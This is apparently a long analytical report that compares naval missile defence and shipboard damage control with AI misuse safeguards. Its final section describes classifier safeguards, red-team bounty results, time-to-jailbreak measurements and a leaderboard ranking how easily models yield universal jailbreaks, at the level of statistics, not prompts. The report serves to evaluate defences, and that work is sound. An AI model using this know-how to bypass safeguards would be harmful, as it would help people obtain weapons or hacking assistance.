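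The Board thought that quick and correct reactions might have defeated the attack. Schulte instead attributed the crew's failure to respond to limited space and a lack of forewarning. He was writing in 1994, and the Ministry of Defence published none of the Board's findings until 2006, when it released a censored version (MercoPress, *Findings into the loss of HMS Sheffield become public*, 2006). The full report came out only in 2017. Schulte was right to count Sheffield among the ships that had defences and did not use them, but his explanation leaves out Glasgow's warning.

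One of the two Exocets missed. The other tore a hole in Sheffield's side a little above the waterline and ruptured a fuel tank. Fragments broke the fire main, the pipe that carried sea water to the ship's hoses. Large fires started at once, and thick black smoke spread through the ship. Without the fire main, the crew had to rely on portable pumps and buckets, and could do little more than cool the outside of the burning area. They did not set up an emergency headquarters, and many did not know where the ship's commanders were. Some hatches were too small for men wearing breathing apparatus.

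After about four hours the captain ordered everyone off, partly because he feared the fire would reach the missile magazine. The burnt-out ship stayed afloat for six days, then sank under tow in rough seas. The Royal Navy's *HMS Medway hosts Falklands veteran for HMS Sheffield remembrance service* (2026) reports 20 dead and 26 injured.

Accounts differ on whether the warhead exploded. According to the South African Legion, the Board concluded that it did not, although some of the crew disagreed. That November a defence minister told Parliament that the government could not be certain but had indications that it had not exploded (Hansard, 1982). In 2015 analysts re-examined the damage with methods that had not existed in 1982 and concluded that the warhead had exploded. Schulte and Wills both repeat the older view, but the 2015 finding is probably better, since it also drew on later weapon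 trials. Either way, the crew lost the ship because they could not put out the fire.

The loss of Sheffield resembles that of the Israeli destroyer Eilat, which Egyptian missiles sank in 1967. Israeli intelligence knew there were missiles at Port Said, but nobody told Eilat's captain. In both cases someone on the defending side had the necessary information, but it did not reach the right person or that person did not act on it, and the ship was lost as a result. An AI developer can waste a warning about a suspicious account in the same way.

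### Ambuscade and the Atlantic Conveyor

On 25 May, three weeks after the attack on Sheffield, two Argentine jets each fired an Exocet at the British frigate HMS Ambuscade. This time the crew detected the launches and fired chaff in time. The missiles flew into the chaff cloud and missed the frigate.

The missiles came out of the other side still searching for a target and locked on to the Atlantic Conveyor, a large container ship that the navy had converted to carry aircraft and helicopters. People on board fired at the missiles with machine guns and small arms, but both hit. Twelve sailors died, and uncontrollable fires destroyed the ship, which sank under tow a few days later.

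This was a complete success for Ambuscade, and it is one of the six engagements behind Schulte's finding about soft kill. But both missiles hit another ship in the fleet, the Atlantic Conveyor. Schulte entered them in his tables twice, as two misses against Ambuscade and two hits on the Atlantic Conveyor.

Something similar had happened in 1973, when Syrian missile boats sheltered behind merchant ships and came out to fire. Four Israeli missiles hit three of the merchant ships instead, and all three sank. Schulte seems to have counted these missiles twice as well. If he had counted all six diverted missiles as hits, the rate for defended ships would have been 31 per cent rather than 26. That is still far below the rate for ships that did nothing, so the defences did more than divert damage to other ships, but they prevented less harm than the original figure suggests.

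A fleet commander is responsible for every ship in the fleet and can keep valuable, poorly defended ones away from places where a diverted missile might go. An AI developer can't control what happens after a refusal. The developer can record a blocked request as a success even if the user then gets the answer from a less protected model. To know whether a filter reduced harm, someone would have to find out what the refused users did next.

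### The Red Sea and the fighting with Iran

Wills (2022) updated Schulte's record with four attacks. Hezbollah hit the Israeli corvette Hanit off Beirut in 2006, and Ukraine sank the Russian cruiser Moskva in 2022. Both ships had defences that they did not use. In 2016 the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, hit the unarmed transport Swift. Soon afterwards they fired at the American destroyers Mason and Nitze, which defended themselves successfully.

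Wills acknowledges that details of all four attacks remain unclear. In his earlier article, he noted that many of the warships hit since 1967 were struck by only one or two missiles, an attack they should have been able to handle. The American frigate USS Stark, hit by two Iraqi Exocets in 1987, was another example. Such cases show what happens to unprepared ships, but not how many missiles it would take to overwhelm a prepared one. Wills suggested finding out by fitting a retired cruiser with automated defences and firing salvos at it. AI developers can run such tests more easily, because they can attack their own safeguards repeatedly without losing anything.

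The Houthis began a much longer campaign against shipping in the Red Sea in November 2023. In his article for the Center for Maritime Strategy, Wills estimated that by March 2024 they had hit none of the warships and only 2 to 5 per cent of the merchant ships they attacked. The estimate for merchant ships is very rough, since accounts of how many came under attack ranged from 40 to 70. Wills also counted ships, whereas Schulte counted missiles, so their figures are not comparable. The merchant ships had no defences of their own, but American and allied warships were there to protect them.

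Wills gives several reasons for caution about this success. The Houthis mostly used old missile designs or missiles they had built from smuggled parts, and they did not fire them in large salvos. Technical problems forced a Danish frigate to leave the operation, and a Belgian one had similar trouble. He also expected the risk to grow as crews tired and equipment wore out.

The fighting between the United States and Iran in 2026 involved a better-armed opponent. *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* (Bahtic, 2026) reports that the destroyer USS Spruance shot down twelve drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles during a deployment that ended in November. Schulte could confirm only one such interception in 25 years of missile combat. This is good evidence that ships have become better at shooting missiles down, but the hit rate is unknown because the article does not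 give the number of missiles the Iranians fired or the number of interceptors Spruance used.

Some of the other claims conflict. In September, Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced that ballistic missiles had badly damaged two American destroyers, the Delbert D. Black and the John Paul Jones, but gave no details of the damage, according to Naval Today's *Iran says ballistic missiles struck two US Navy destroyers* (2026). The American command in the region said that Iran had targeted one warship twice in two days, that the ship had evaded both attacks and was still on patrol, and that no Americans were hurt. The American version is more specific, and a badly damaged destroyer would be hard to hide, but both sides had reasons to distort what happened. "Evaded" could also mean that the ship shot the missiles down, decoyed them or was lucky.

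In response, American forces ordered the crews off five Iranian oil tankers and then destroyed the ships. They had destroyed three others a few days earlier, after an attempted attack on an aircraft carrier and a destroyer. If the American account is right, the warships were undamaged in this exchange and the ships lost were tankers.

### The cost of stopping a missile

Even a successful defence can be a bad bargain if it costs far more than the attack. Suppose, in round numbers, that an interceptor costs $2 million, an attack drone costs $20,000, and a ship fires two interceptors at each drone to be safe. The defender then spends $4 million to stop each drone, 200 times what the attacker spent.

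It can still be right to fire. If a hit would do $200 million of damage, spending $4 million to stop the drone is worthwhile as long as the drone has more than a 2 per cent chance of hitting, even without counting the lives of the crew. The calculation depends on how much damage the drone could do, not on its price.

The price matters more when the attacks keep coming. A ship that carries 60 interceptors and fires two at each drone can deal with 30 drones before it has to leave to reload. If the drones cost $20,000 each, the attacker can use up those interceptors for $600,000 and save its expensive missiles until the ship has run out. Captains can use fewer interceptors by firing guns at drones, which is much cheaper but means letting the drones come closer.

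Chaff is cheap too, and one cloud can draw off several missiles, but it only works on weapons that find their target by radar. A drone that steers by camera or flies to fixed coordinates is unaffected by it, so a navy cannot rely on decoys alone, however well they have worked against Exocets.

Schulte's own calculations suggest that alertness has limits as well. Using hit rates from 1982 onwards, he estimated that three Exocets fired together would put a surprised American Perry-class frigate out of action, and five would sink it. If the crew were alert, it would take four to disable the ship and seven to sink it. An attacker could therefore make up for the crew's alertness with one or two more missiles. These estimates rest on the same small and uneven set of cases as the 45 per cent figure, so they may understate how well modern defences work.

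For this reason Schulte did not want the navy to depend on missile defence alone. He recommended decoys for every warship operating near an enemy coast, and argued that the navy must either get better at stopping missiles or build ships that could take more hits. He cited research at a navy laboratory into a design that would give a ship five times the staying power for 25 per cent more money. No such ship had been tested in battle, but if the estimate was even roughly right, Hughes's tougher ships would have been good value.

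An automatic AI filter can check another request for very little money and, unlike a ship's interceptors, is not used up. The people who review suspicious accounts are more like interceptors, because their number is limited and each case takes time. An attacker can cheaply keep them busy by opening thousands of accounts. A developer that moved money from filters to human review would therefore face more of the navy's cost problem, unless software could first dismiss most of the false alarms.

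## How damage control has saved ships, and when it has failed

Damage control, the crew's work against fire and flooding after a hit, has saved ships that seemed certain to sink. When it has failed, navies have lost ships that were still afloat hours after the first damage.

### How damage control works

A crew cannot pump water out as fast as it enters through a large hole. Water enters at a speed of roughly √(2gh), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the hole's depth below the waterline. At three metres, that is 7.7 metres per second. The stream narrows to about 60 per cent of the opening, so a hole of one square metre lets in about 4.6 tonnes of water every second. A portable pump of the kind the US Navy used in the 1980s moved about 16 litres a second, so a crew would have needed nearly 300 of them to keep up.

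Shipbuilders therefore divide the hull with watertight walls, called bulkheads. The crew gives up the flooded compartment and works to keep the bulkheads around it from failing, propping up any that start to bulge. When the British destroyer Nottingham ran onto a rock near Lord Howe Island in 2002, five compartments flooded. According to the Royal Australian Navy, its engines and generators still ran long enough to get it clear of the rock and into sheltered water.

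Ships need separate boundaries against fire, because it can cross a bulkhead through doors, ventilation ducts and cables. Darwin (1988) explains in *U.S.S. 'Stark' Battle Damage and Fire Protection Lessons Learned* that American designers had divided warships into fire zones since the mid-1960s. The walls between zones run from the keel up through the superstructure, and in newer designs each zone has separate ventilation. Smoke matters as much as flame, and Dimmer and Woodfine wrote in *Fire-Fighting & Damage Control in Surface Warships* (1984) that it can fill a whole ship within minutes. On HMS Sheffield the smoke was so thick that the crew could not find the valves needed to restore the water supply.

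That water comes from the fire main, a loop of pipe with valves along it. If a hit breaks the loop, the crew can close the valves on either side of the break and feed the rest of the loop from pumps elsewhere. Dimmer and Woodfine wanted at least one pump in every smoke zone and at least one that did not depend on the ship's electricity. They also wanted two more pumps than the worst fire would require, since one might be under repair and a hit might destroy another.

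Repair parties carry out most of the damage control after a hit. They keep hoses, breathing apparatus and timber in several places around the ship so that one explosion does not destroy all the equipment. They close doors and hatches, find the damage, isolate broken pipes and cool the decks and bulkheads around the fire before trying to put it out.

The British order of priorities was "fight, float, move". Dimmer and Woodfine defended it because a warship that cannot fight is of little use to the fleet. But on a badly damaged ship, staying afloat has to come first, and the water used to fight a fire can make that harder. On the 3,900-ton Stark, one main fire pump at full output could bring in about 230 tonnes of water an hour.

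### Two aircraft carriers and the destroyers off Okinawa

Navies had learned most of this before anti-ship missiles were common. On 19 March 1945 a Japanese aircraft dropped two bombs on the American carrier USS Franklin, whose decks were crowded with fuelled and armed planes. The fires and explosions killed more than 700 men. The crew kept the ship afloat, and it later reached New York under its own power, but it never went back into action. The American naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison, quoted by the Royal Australian Navy, thought that courage alone would not have saved the ship, and credited the fire-fighting schools and better techniques that the US Navy had introduced in 1942 and 1943.

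The Japanese carrier Taihō had an armoured flight deck, which Franklin lacked, but the armour could not protect it from a damage-control mistake below deck. On 19 June 1944 a single torpedo from an American submarine cracked its aviation fuel tanks. Taihō could still steam at high speed, but fuel vapour was collecting inside the hull. An inexperienced damage-control officer tried to clear the vapour by opening the ventilation, which spread it through the whole ship. More than six hours after the torpedo hit, the vapour exploded, and Taihō sank that afternoon.

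Franklin also had an armoured hangar deck. Earlier in the war, the crew of the battleship Warspite needed damage control after a guided bomb went through six decks. Navies used armour and damage control together for as long as they built heavily armoured ships, so damage control did not begin as a replacement for armour.

Destroyers had no armour. Carter, a retired rear admiral writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, studied the 148 American destroyers and smaller escorts in the Okinawa campaign of 1945. Japanese suicide aircraft sank 15 and damaged 43 so badly that they had to leave for repairs. Another 14 were hit but fought on. Nearly four in five of the 72 ships hit stayed afloat, but only about one in five could continue the battle. Carter attributes much of the difference between ships to chance, such as where the aircraft struck and whether its bomb exploded.

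### USS Stark

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark, which was patrolling alone in the Persian Gulf. The crew had been tracking the jet but fired no weapons or decoys. The times below come mainly from the official 1987 investigation, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released with parts blacked out.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:09 | The first missile hits, and the second follows 20 to 30 seconds later |
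| 21:20 | The crew has closed the watertight doors and hatches |
| 21:30 | The officer in charge of damage control reaches his post |
| 21:38 | The crew shuts off the broken part of the fire main and restores pressure in the rear of the ship |
| 23:03 | The captain stops the engines so that a portable pump on the bow can draw water |
| 23:30 | A salvage tug arrives and begins cooling the missile magazine from outside |
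| 01:14 | The firefighters in the rear of the ship run out of oxygen canisters |
| 01:34 | The destroyer Waddell arrives with more supplies |
| About 10:00 | The crew has confined the main fires to two compartments |
| 20:00 | With the fires out, another destroyer begins towing Stark to Bahrain |

Darwin, of the Navy's ship engineering command, puts the tug's arrival almost an hour later.

The first missile's warhead did not explode, but the investigators judged that this missile did more damage than the second because it carried burning propellant further into the ship. The second exploded just inside the hull and vented part of its heat outwards. Together they set the crew's sleeping quarters on fire almost at once. The attack killed thirty-seven men, but nobody died or was seriously injured in the long effort to save the ship.

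The missiles also broke the fire main and destroyed several of its valves. Two of the ship's five fire pumps were already out of order, and none was in the forward part of the hull, where a pump's water intake could disturb the sonar. When the crew isolated the break, water returned to the rear of the ship but not to the front, where the magazine's sprinklers were. Men carried hoses over the superstructure and down a rope ladder, and one sailor spent nearly 13 hours in the magazine spraying its missiles to keep them cool, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Stark (FFG-31)*.

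For many hours firefighters on Stark could get no closer than 40 feet to the fire. They cooled the surrounding metal and waited for the fire to burn out, which stopped most of the sideways spread but was less successful at stopping the fire from spreading upwards. The decks above had no fire insulation, and heat passing through the steel ignited a room of radar equipment an hour or two after the hits. About two hours later the combat information centre above it caught fire too. By the end, one short-range gun was the only part of the ship's combat system that still worked.

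Darwin calls training a dominant factor in saving the ship, and the details support him. According to a later account from the U.S. Naval Institute, the crew had practised finding their way blindfolded less than a week before the attack, and most of those who escaped the burning compartments did so in smoke. An earlier article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1988) describes a rule that nobody on Stark, in any job, could be promoted without qualifying in damage control. The ship lost several of its most experienced firefighters in the first minute but still had 35 men qualified to lead a team at the scene of a fire. However, none of the drills had been as bad as the real thing, according to the article.

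The crew was also lucky. The sea was calm, and according to the investigators, Stark had 331 oxygen canisters aboard instead of its allowance of 108. Carter attributes the extra canisters to preparations for an inspection. The Naval History and Heritage Command gives much lower figures, 40 canisters against an allowance of 22, but the investigators checked the ship's own supply lists. Even with the extra canisters, the crew needed help from other ships that night.

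The investigation estimated the repairs at $142 million, give or take 40 per cent. The shipyard finished on 30 August 1988, 15 and a half months after the attack, and a Navy spokeswoman told the Deseret News that month that the cost had stayed under $90 million. Congress spent $64 million, less than either repair figure, on extra damage-control equipment for the whole fleet, including breathing apparatus and cameras that can see through smoke.

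### USS Samuel B. Roberts

Eleven months after the attack on Stark, USS Samuel B. Roberts, a ship of the same class, hit an Iranian mine in the Gulf. A lookout had seen mines ahead shortly before 5 p.m. on 14 April 1988. The captain, Paul Rinn, sent the crew to battle stations and ordered the men below up on deck, because a mine would do its damage low in the hull. The ship struck the mine while backing out of the minefield.

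According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Samuel B. Roberts (FFG-58)*, the explosion broke the keel, tore a 21-foot hole in the side and let in 2,000 tons of water. It also damaged three of the four generators and cut the power. A sailor trapped below started the fourth generator by an emergency method the crew called a suicide start, and within five minutes the pumps had power again. Ten men were severely injured, but nobody died. Rinn's order to come up on deck probably saved several lives, and he could give it only because the lookout had warned him.

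Two machinery spaces flooded immediately and a third began to fill. *Mine Strike!*, a photographic history, shows the props the crew used to brace a weakened bulkhead between one of the flooded machinery spaces and the main storeroom. If that bulkhead had burst, the ship might have sunk. Other sailors ran steel cables across the cracked superstructure to hold it together. When fire threatened the gun magazine, they formed a line and passed the shells up to the open deck.

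*The Captain of a Navy Frigate Saved His Sinking Ship*, a Military.com article, credits Rinn with saving the ship by not fighting a fire. The ship had already taken on so much water that more from the hoses could have sunk it. The crew did put out fires on four decks, so he presumably dealt with the flooding first. *Mine Strike!* puts the whole effort at five hours, and the Naval History and Heritage Command puts it at seven.

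Rinn had trained cooks and radio operators for repair parties, and he later told the Naval Postgraduate School that they saved the ship. The crew had also gone through fleet training after the attack on Stark, by which time the Navy had made its major-fire drill harder. Crew members said the lessons from Stark helped them. This is unusually direct evidence of one crew's experience helping another, although it rests on the sailors' later accounts.

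*Repair of Damage to the Guided Missile Frigate USS Samuel B. Roberts* (Landau and Lardie, 1989) describes how the mine destroyed the main engine room and bent the hull. A Dutch heavy-lift ship carried the frigate back to a shipyard in Maine. Published figures for the cost of the repair range from about $90 million to $96 million. The frigate then served until 2015.

### USS Bonhomme Richard

On the morning of 12 July 2020, a fire started in a vehicle storage area low in USS Bonhomme Richard, an amphibious assault ship about ten times the size of Stark. The ship was in port at San Diego, near the end of a long refit. No weapon had hit it, and professional firefighters were close by. The fire burned for more than four days. The Navy estimated that repairs would take five to seven years and cost $2.5 billion to $3.2 billion, and scrapped the ship instead.

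The Navy's investigation, led by Vice Admiral Scott Conn and published in October 2021, concluded that someone had started the fire deliberately, but that the Navy lost the ship because responders could not put it out. About 87 per cent of the ship's fire stations were out of use. Hoses and cables for the refit ran through doorways, so the crew could not quickly close the doors. Nobody pressed the button that would have released firefighting foam, and none of the sailors interviewed knew where it was or what it did. In drills before the fire, the crew had failed 14 times in a row to get water or foam onto a simulated fire in the time allowed. On the day of the fire, the sailors and civilian fire crews struggled to work together.

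A court-martial later acquitted the sailor whom the Navy had charged with arson. The acquittal leaves the cause of the fire in doubt but does not affect the findings about the response.

On paper, Bonhomme Richard was better equipped to survive a fire than Stark, but the refit had put much of that equipment out of use, and the crew had not practised enough to make up for it. A list of safety systems is therefore a poor guide to how well a ship, or a hospital with backup computers, would recover, and only a realistic drill can show that.

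### The cruiser Moskva

Much less is certain about the Russian cruiser Moskva. It caught fire in the Black Sea on 13 April 2022 and sank the next day under tow. Ukraine said it had hit the ship with two missiles. Russia's defence ministry said at the time that a fire had set off ammunition and that the ship had gone down in a storm. Photographs taken before the ship sank show heavy damage amidships and scorch marks around portholes well away from that damage.

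The rest is inference. Wills reasonably takes the scorch marks as signs of a massive fire. He also cites a NATO colleague who visited the ship in 2007 and found flammable panelling and poorly maintained damage-control equipment, though the equipment could have improved or deteriorated over the next fifteen years. Wills says commercial wargames had suggested that a ship of this class could survive several missiles, but the games could have been wrong.

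Poor damage control would explain the loss of Moskva, but so would a hit that set off the ship's own missiles. The photographs do not show whether the crew had water in the hoses or how long they fought the fire before leaving. Without a detailed account of what the crew did, the sinking is weak evidence about damage control.

### The conditions for recovery

Damage control is only possible if the ship survives long enough for the crew to act. The Italian battleship Roma was still afloat after the first guided bomb hit it in 1943, but the second set off a magazine a few minutes later, and the crew had no chance to save the ship. Histories of damage control mostly cover ships that lasted long enough for the crew to try it, which makes recovery look more reliable than it is. Damage control also came too late for most of the 37 men who died on Stark, and the $90 million repair bill does not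 reflect their deaths.

The damage also has to spread slowly enough for the crew to fight it. On Stark the fire took an hour or more to pass through each deck, and on Samuel B. Roberts the crew had time to brace the weakened bulkhead before it could give way. Some AI misuse would also leave time to respond. If malicious software needs a day to reach a company's backups, for example, the staff may be able to disconnect them first. But there may be nothing left to protect once a fraudster has emptied an account in a single transfer.

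Most of the preparation for saving a ship has to be done years before it is damaged. The U.S. Naval Institute article gives a sailor's rule of thumb that nine tenths of the work comes before the damage. When Stark lost water in the front of the ship, it was too late to install a pump there. Dimmer and Woodfine had recommended a pump in every zone three years earlier, after the Falklands War, and even that was partly an old lesson. They wrote that the Royal Navy had forgotten some of what it learned in the Second World War while trying to save weight and money and make ships more comfortable. After many years without a major war, designers no longer knew the reasons for some of the standards and relaxed them. Any institution that prepares for rare attacks faces the same temptation to relax its standards.

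Crews have to keep practising because their skills fade faster than a ship's pumps wear out. Stark's captain went through the fire and flooding trainer with everyone else shortly before the ship deployed. A bank or water company that relied on recovery would also have to take staff away from their normal work every year, and a budget that covered only equipment would leave out much of the cost.

Stark also depended on outside help. Other ships sent firefighters, oxygen canisters and medical supplies, and the tug cooled a magazine that the crew could barely reach. They could help because the Iraqi jet had attacked only one ship. If an attacker used AI to hit many hospitals at once, each might have a sound recovery plan that relied on borrowing specialists from the others, and there would not be enough to go round.

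## Output safeguards on hosted models

By 1943 it probably cost attackers less to defeat a battleship's deck armour than it would have cost defenders to thicken it. The case for moving money away from output hardening rests on the assumption that something similar has happened to refusals and filters. Hosted models are the best place to check this, because the provider controls every layer and can change it at any time.

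### Refusals and classifiers

Developers start by training the model itself to produce more of the kinds of answers that people rate highly. If the raters reward refusals of dangerous requests, the model learns to refuse them. Bengio and colleagues describe a further step, adversarial training, in which developers write their own attacks and train the model to resist them.

A jailbreak is a successful attack on these safeguards. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, in which one method gets a model to answer most harmful requests in a domain. Someone who tricks a model into answering one question about nerve agents has only a fragment of information, but with a universal jailbreak they can keep getting answers until the work is finished.

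Refusal training is now only part of the defence on the best-protected models. The provider also uses classifiers, AI systems that score how likely text is to be harmful. An input classifier scores the request, and an output classifier scores the reply as the model produces it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If a score passes a set threshold, the provider blocks the request or cuts off the reply. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also interrupts more harmless exchanges, such as help with chemistry homework.

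### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented system of this kind, developed by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The developers write a "constitution", a list in plain English of what the model may and may not discuss. For chemical weapons, the list allows explanations of school chemistry and forbids advice on purifying restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training then writes thousands of examples of allowed and forbidden requests and replies. The developers translate and paraphrase these examples, disguise some with known jailbreak techniques, and train the classifiers on them along with a large amount of harmless text. To cover a new danger, they edit the list and generate new examples.

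The output classifier has to score a reply before it is complete. After each token it estimates p(y = 1 | t₁, …, tₖ), the probability that the whole reply will be harmful given its first k tokens. The provider stops the reply at the first token where this estimate exceeds the threshold.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype protected by classifiers, and about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (range 3,200 to 7,400). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. Many of the best attempts exploited the marking scheme rather than getting past the classifiers, for instance by drawing out very long replies that earned marks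 through volume. One apparent success was caused by a software fault that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the reply.

The prototype achieved this by refusing about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, too much for paying customers to accept. Anthropic then built a more lenient version that needed less computing power and covered only chemical weapons, and tested it with computer-generated attacks. It blocked more than 95 per cent of them, while the same model with refusal training alone blocked 14 per cent. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Running the model with the classifiers took 23.7 per cent more computing power. At the start of 2025, Anthropic had one system that had withstood thousands of hours of human attack and another that customers could accept, but nobody had shown that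 a single system could do both.

Sharma and colleagues also measured what each layer contributed on a sample of the testers' prompts, where the classifiers accounted for most of the reduction in harmful answers. A model without safeguards gave a harmful answer to about 16 per cent of the prompts, a low figure because testers had often reworded the questions until little harm was left in them. Refusal training reduced this to 14 per cent, adding the input classifier to 2 per cent, and adding the output classifier to 0.5 per cent.

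Sharma and colleagues explain why partial success matters by treating weapon-building as a chain of steps. Their most successful tester got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of a detailed answer at each step, the chance of getting one at all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. The calculation assumes that the attacker cannot get the missing answers from a textbook or another model.

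### Later versions and their cost

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that further testing exposed a weakness in Anthropic's original design. The design used separate classifiers for requests and replies, so it missed some replies whose meaning depended on the request. Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the request. This worked better but cost 50% more to run.

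To save money, Anthropic then put a small classifier in front of a larger one. The small one checks everything and passes on about a tenth of the traffic, so it can be set to flag too much. In the latest version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the protected model already computes while writing its reply. The probe calculates p = σ(w·a + b), where a is those numbers, w and b are weights learned from examples, and σ converts the result into a probability. In Cunningham and colleagues' example, which uses an open-weight model, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

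The company paid testers to attack each version. In the table, a jailbreak is serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| Version | Computing cost (original design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Testers' attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
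| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the clearest result. The original design added about 24 per cent to the cost of running a model, according to the 2025 paper, while the latest version adds less than 1 per cent.

The gain in robustness is less certain because the numbers are small. At the original design's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 serious jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, with roughly a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. The three newer versions together provide better evidence, with 8 serious jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, less than half the original rate. But Anthropic changed the questions and the payments during the programme, and the versions protected different Claude models.

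Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the latest version without finding a jailbreak that answered all eight questions at half detail. They found none for the previous version either, but expert attackers outside the payment scheme found universal jailbreaks for it, with a lot of effort and automated tools. Better-equipped attackers may therefore still find a jailbreak when paid testers don't.

Part of the improvement comes from combining defences that fail in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of the probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers. The latest version therefore averages the probe's and classifier's scores whenever the probe raises an alarm. The lower agreement is some evidence that the layers don't all make the same mistakes, but they learned from the same kind of training data and are unlikely to be fully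 independent.

Getting past the classifiers can also make the model less useful. On a multiple-choice science test, Claude Opus 4 scored 74 per cent normally, but 49 and 32 per cent under two of the attacks. More recent research suggests that this loss of performance disappears as models become more capable, so developers should probably not rely on it.

### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, provides an outside check on developers' tests of their own products. The institute, a government body, attacks companies' models with their cooperation and measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. By the time of the report, it had found one in every system it had tested.

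The time needed to bypass safeguards had risen sharply for some models. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. Bypassing the earlier system's safeguards took 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, while bypassing the later system's took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

Davies (2025), whose team at the institute carries out these tests, reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Across companies, the time for recent models ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies calls attack time a rough measure. He also says his team's methods became more sophisticated whenever the defences improved. If so, the rise from 10 minutes to seven hours understates how much stronger the defences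 became.

The better results came from deliberate work on safeguards. In data from a public attack competition, the institute found that general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack (R² = 0.097), so a developer cannot expect its next model to be harder to misuse simply because it is more capable.

Seven hours is not much for a determined group. At an assumed $150 an hour, the expert's time would cost about $1,050, compared with $25 for the model that took 10 minutes. A criminal gang could easily pay that. The obstacle is finding someone with the skill, and the institute expects a novice to need far longer. The safeguards are therefore most effective against people acting alone without expertise, who also have the most to gain from a model's help.

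Developers have made slower progress against hacking. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request in the test and, according to The Decoder, took six hours to develop. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's article on OpenAI's safety documentation, reports that the institute also found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing GPT-5.6 before its release, some within hours. They kept working over long tasks in which the model used software tools. OpenAI says it blocked the specific attacks that the institute reported.

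These repairs are an advantage of hosting. Once a provider fixes a flaw on its own computers, the old attack stops working for everyone, whereas a navy that discovered a weakness in its decks had to bring each ship into a dockyard. In one earlier round of work with the institute, OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses and responded by changing its product, policy enforcement and classifier training.

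### FAR.AI's leaderboard

The institute doesn't name the models in its published comparisons, but FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, does. In July 2026 it launched a public ranking of how well leading hosted models resist misuse. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the ranking in detail.

The researchers began with 67 simple jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from published research, code repositories and online forums, which can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500. They tried these combinations on harmful requests in five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. To reduce the number of tests, they first tried each combination on eight requests per domain, then tried those that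 worked on at least half of the eight on 24 others. Combinations that again worked on at least half went on to the full set of 72. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75 per cent of the full set in a domain.

| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 63 | 385 | $58 |
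| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks worked on Grok 4.5 in at least one domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary for general readers, estimates that it would cost $24 to find an attack that worked for hacking by picking at random. Its dollar figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attacker would pay.

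Grading errors are too small to explain the gap between the models. Timm and colleagues used automated graders and had people check 600 of the results. The graders wrongly counted 2.3 per cent of failed attacks as successes and missed about 24 per cent of the real successes, so the totals for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. The graders did not check whether the answers were scientifically correct. FAR.AI has also tested classifiers for Anthropic, a possible conflict of interest given that Anthropic's model came out near the top, but OpenAI's model did equally well.

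A zero on the leaderboard means that the cheap, ready-made attacks FAR.AI tried all failed, but an expert with a day to spare may still get through. Even if none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.3 per cent, or some 300,000 working attacks among 100 million. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which are the most likely to succeed against strong defences, because they cost much more to run. This omission mattered for GPT-5.5, since FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it but the UK institute's experts found one in six hours.

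FAR.AI has proposed the test as a minimum standard. A developer meets it if no known or easily found combination of the listed techniques can reliably make its model give usable help with these weapons or with hacking. To meet the standard, Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activity as well as its input and output, and testing attacks in combination. They set the standard at what several companies already do in production, so a developer that falls short can hardly argue that it is impossible to meet. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI services.

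The standard's weakness is that a fixed list of attacks encourages developers to train against those attacks in particular. FAR.AI plans to revise the list as attacks change. Even so, the standard would be much more useful for identifying neglected safeguards than for judging which of two well-defended models is safer.

### The cost to legitimate users

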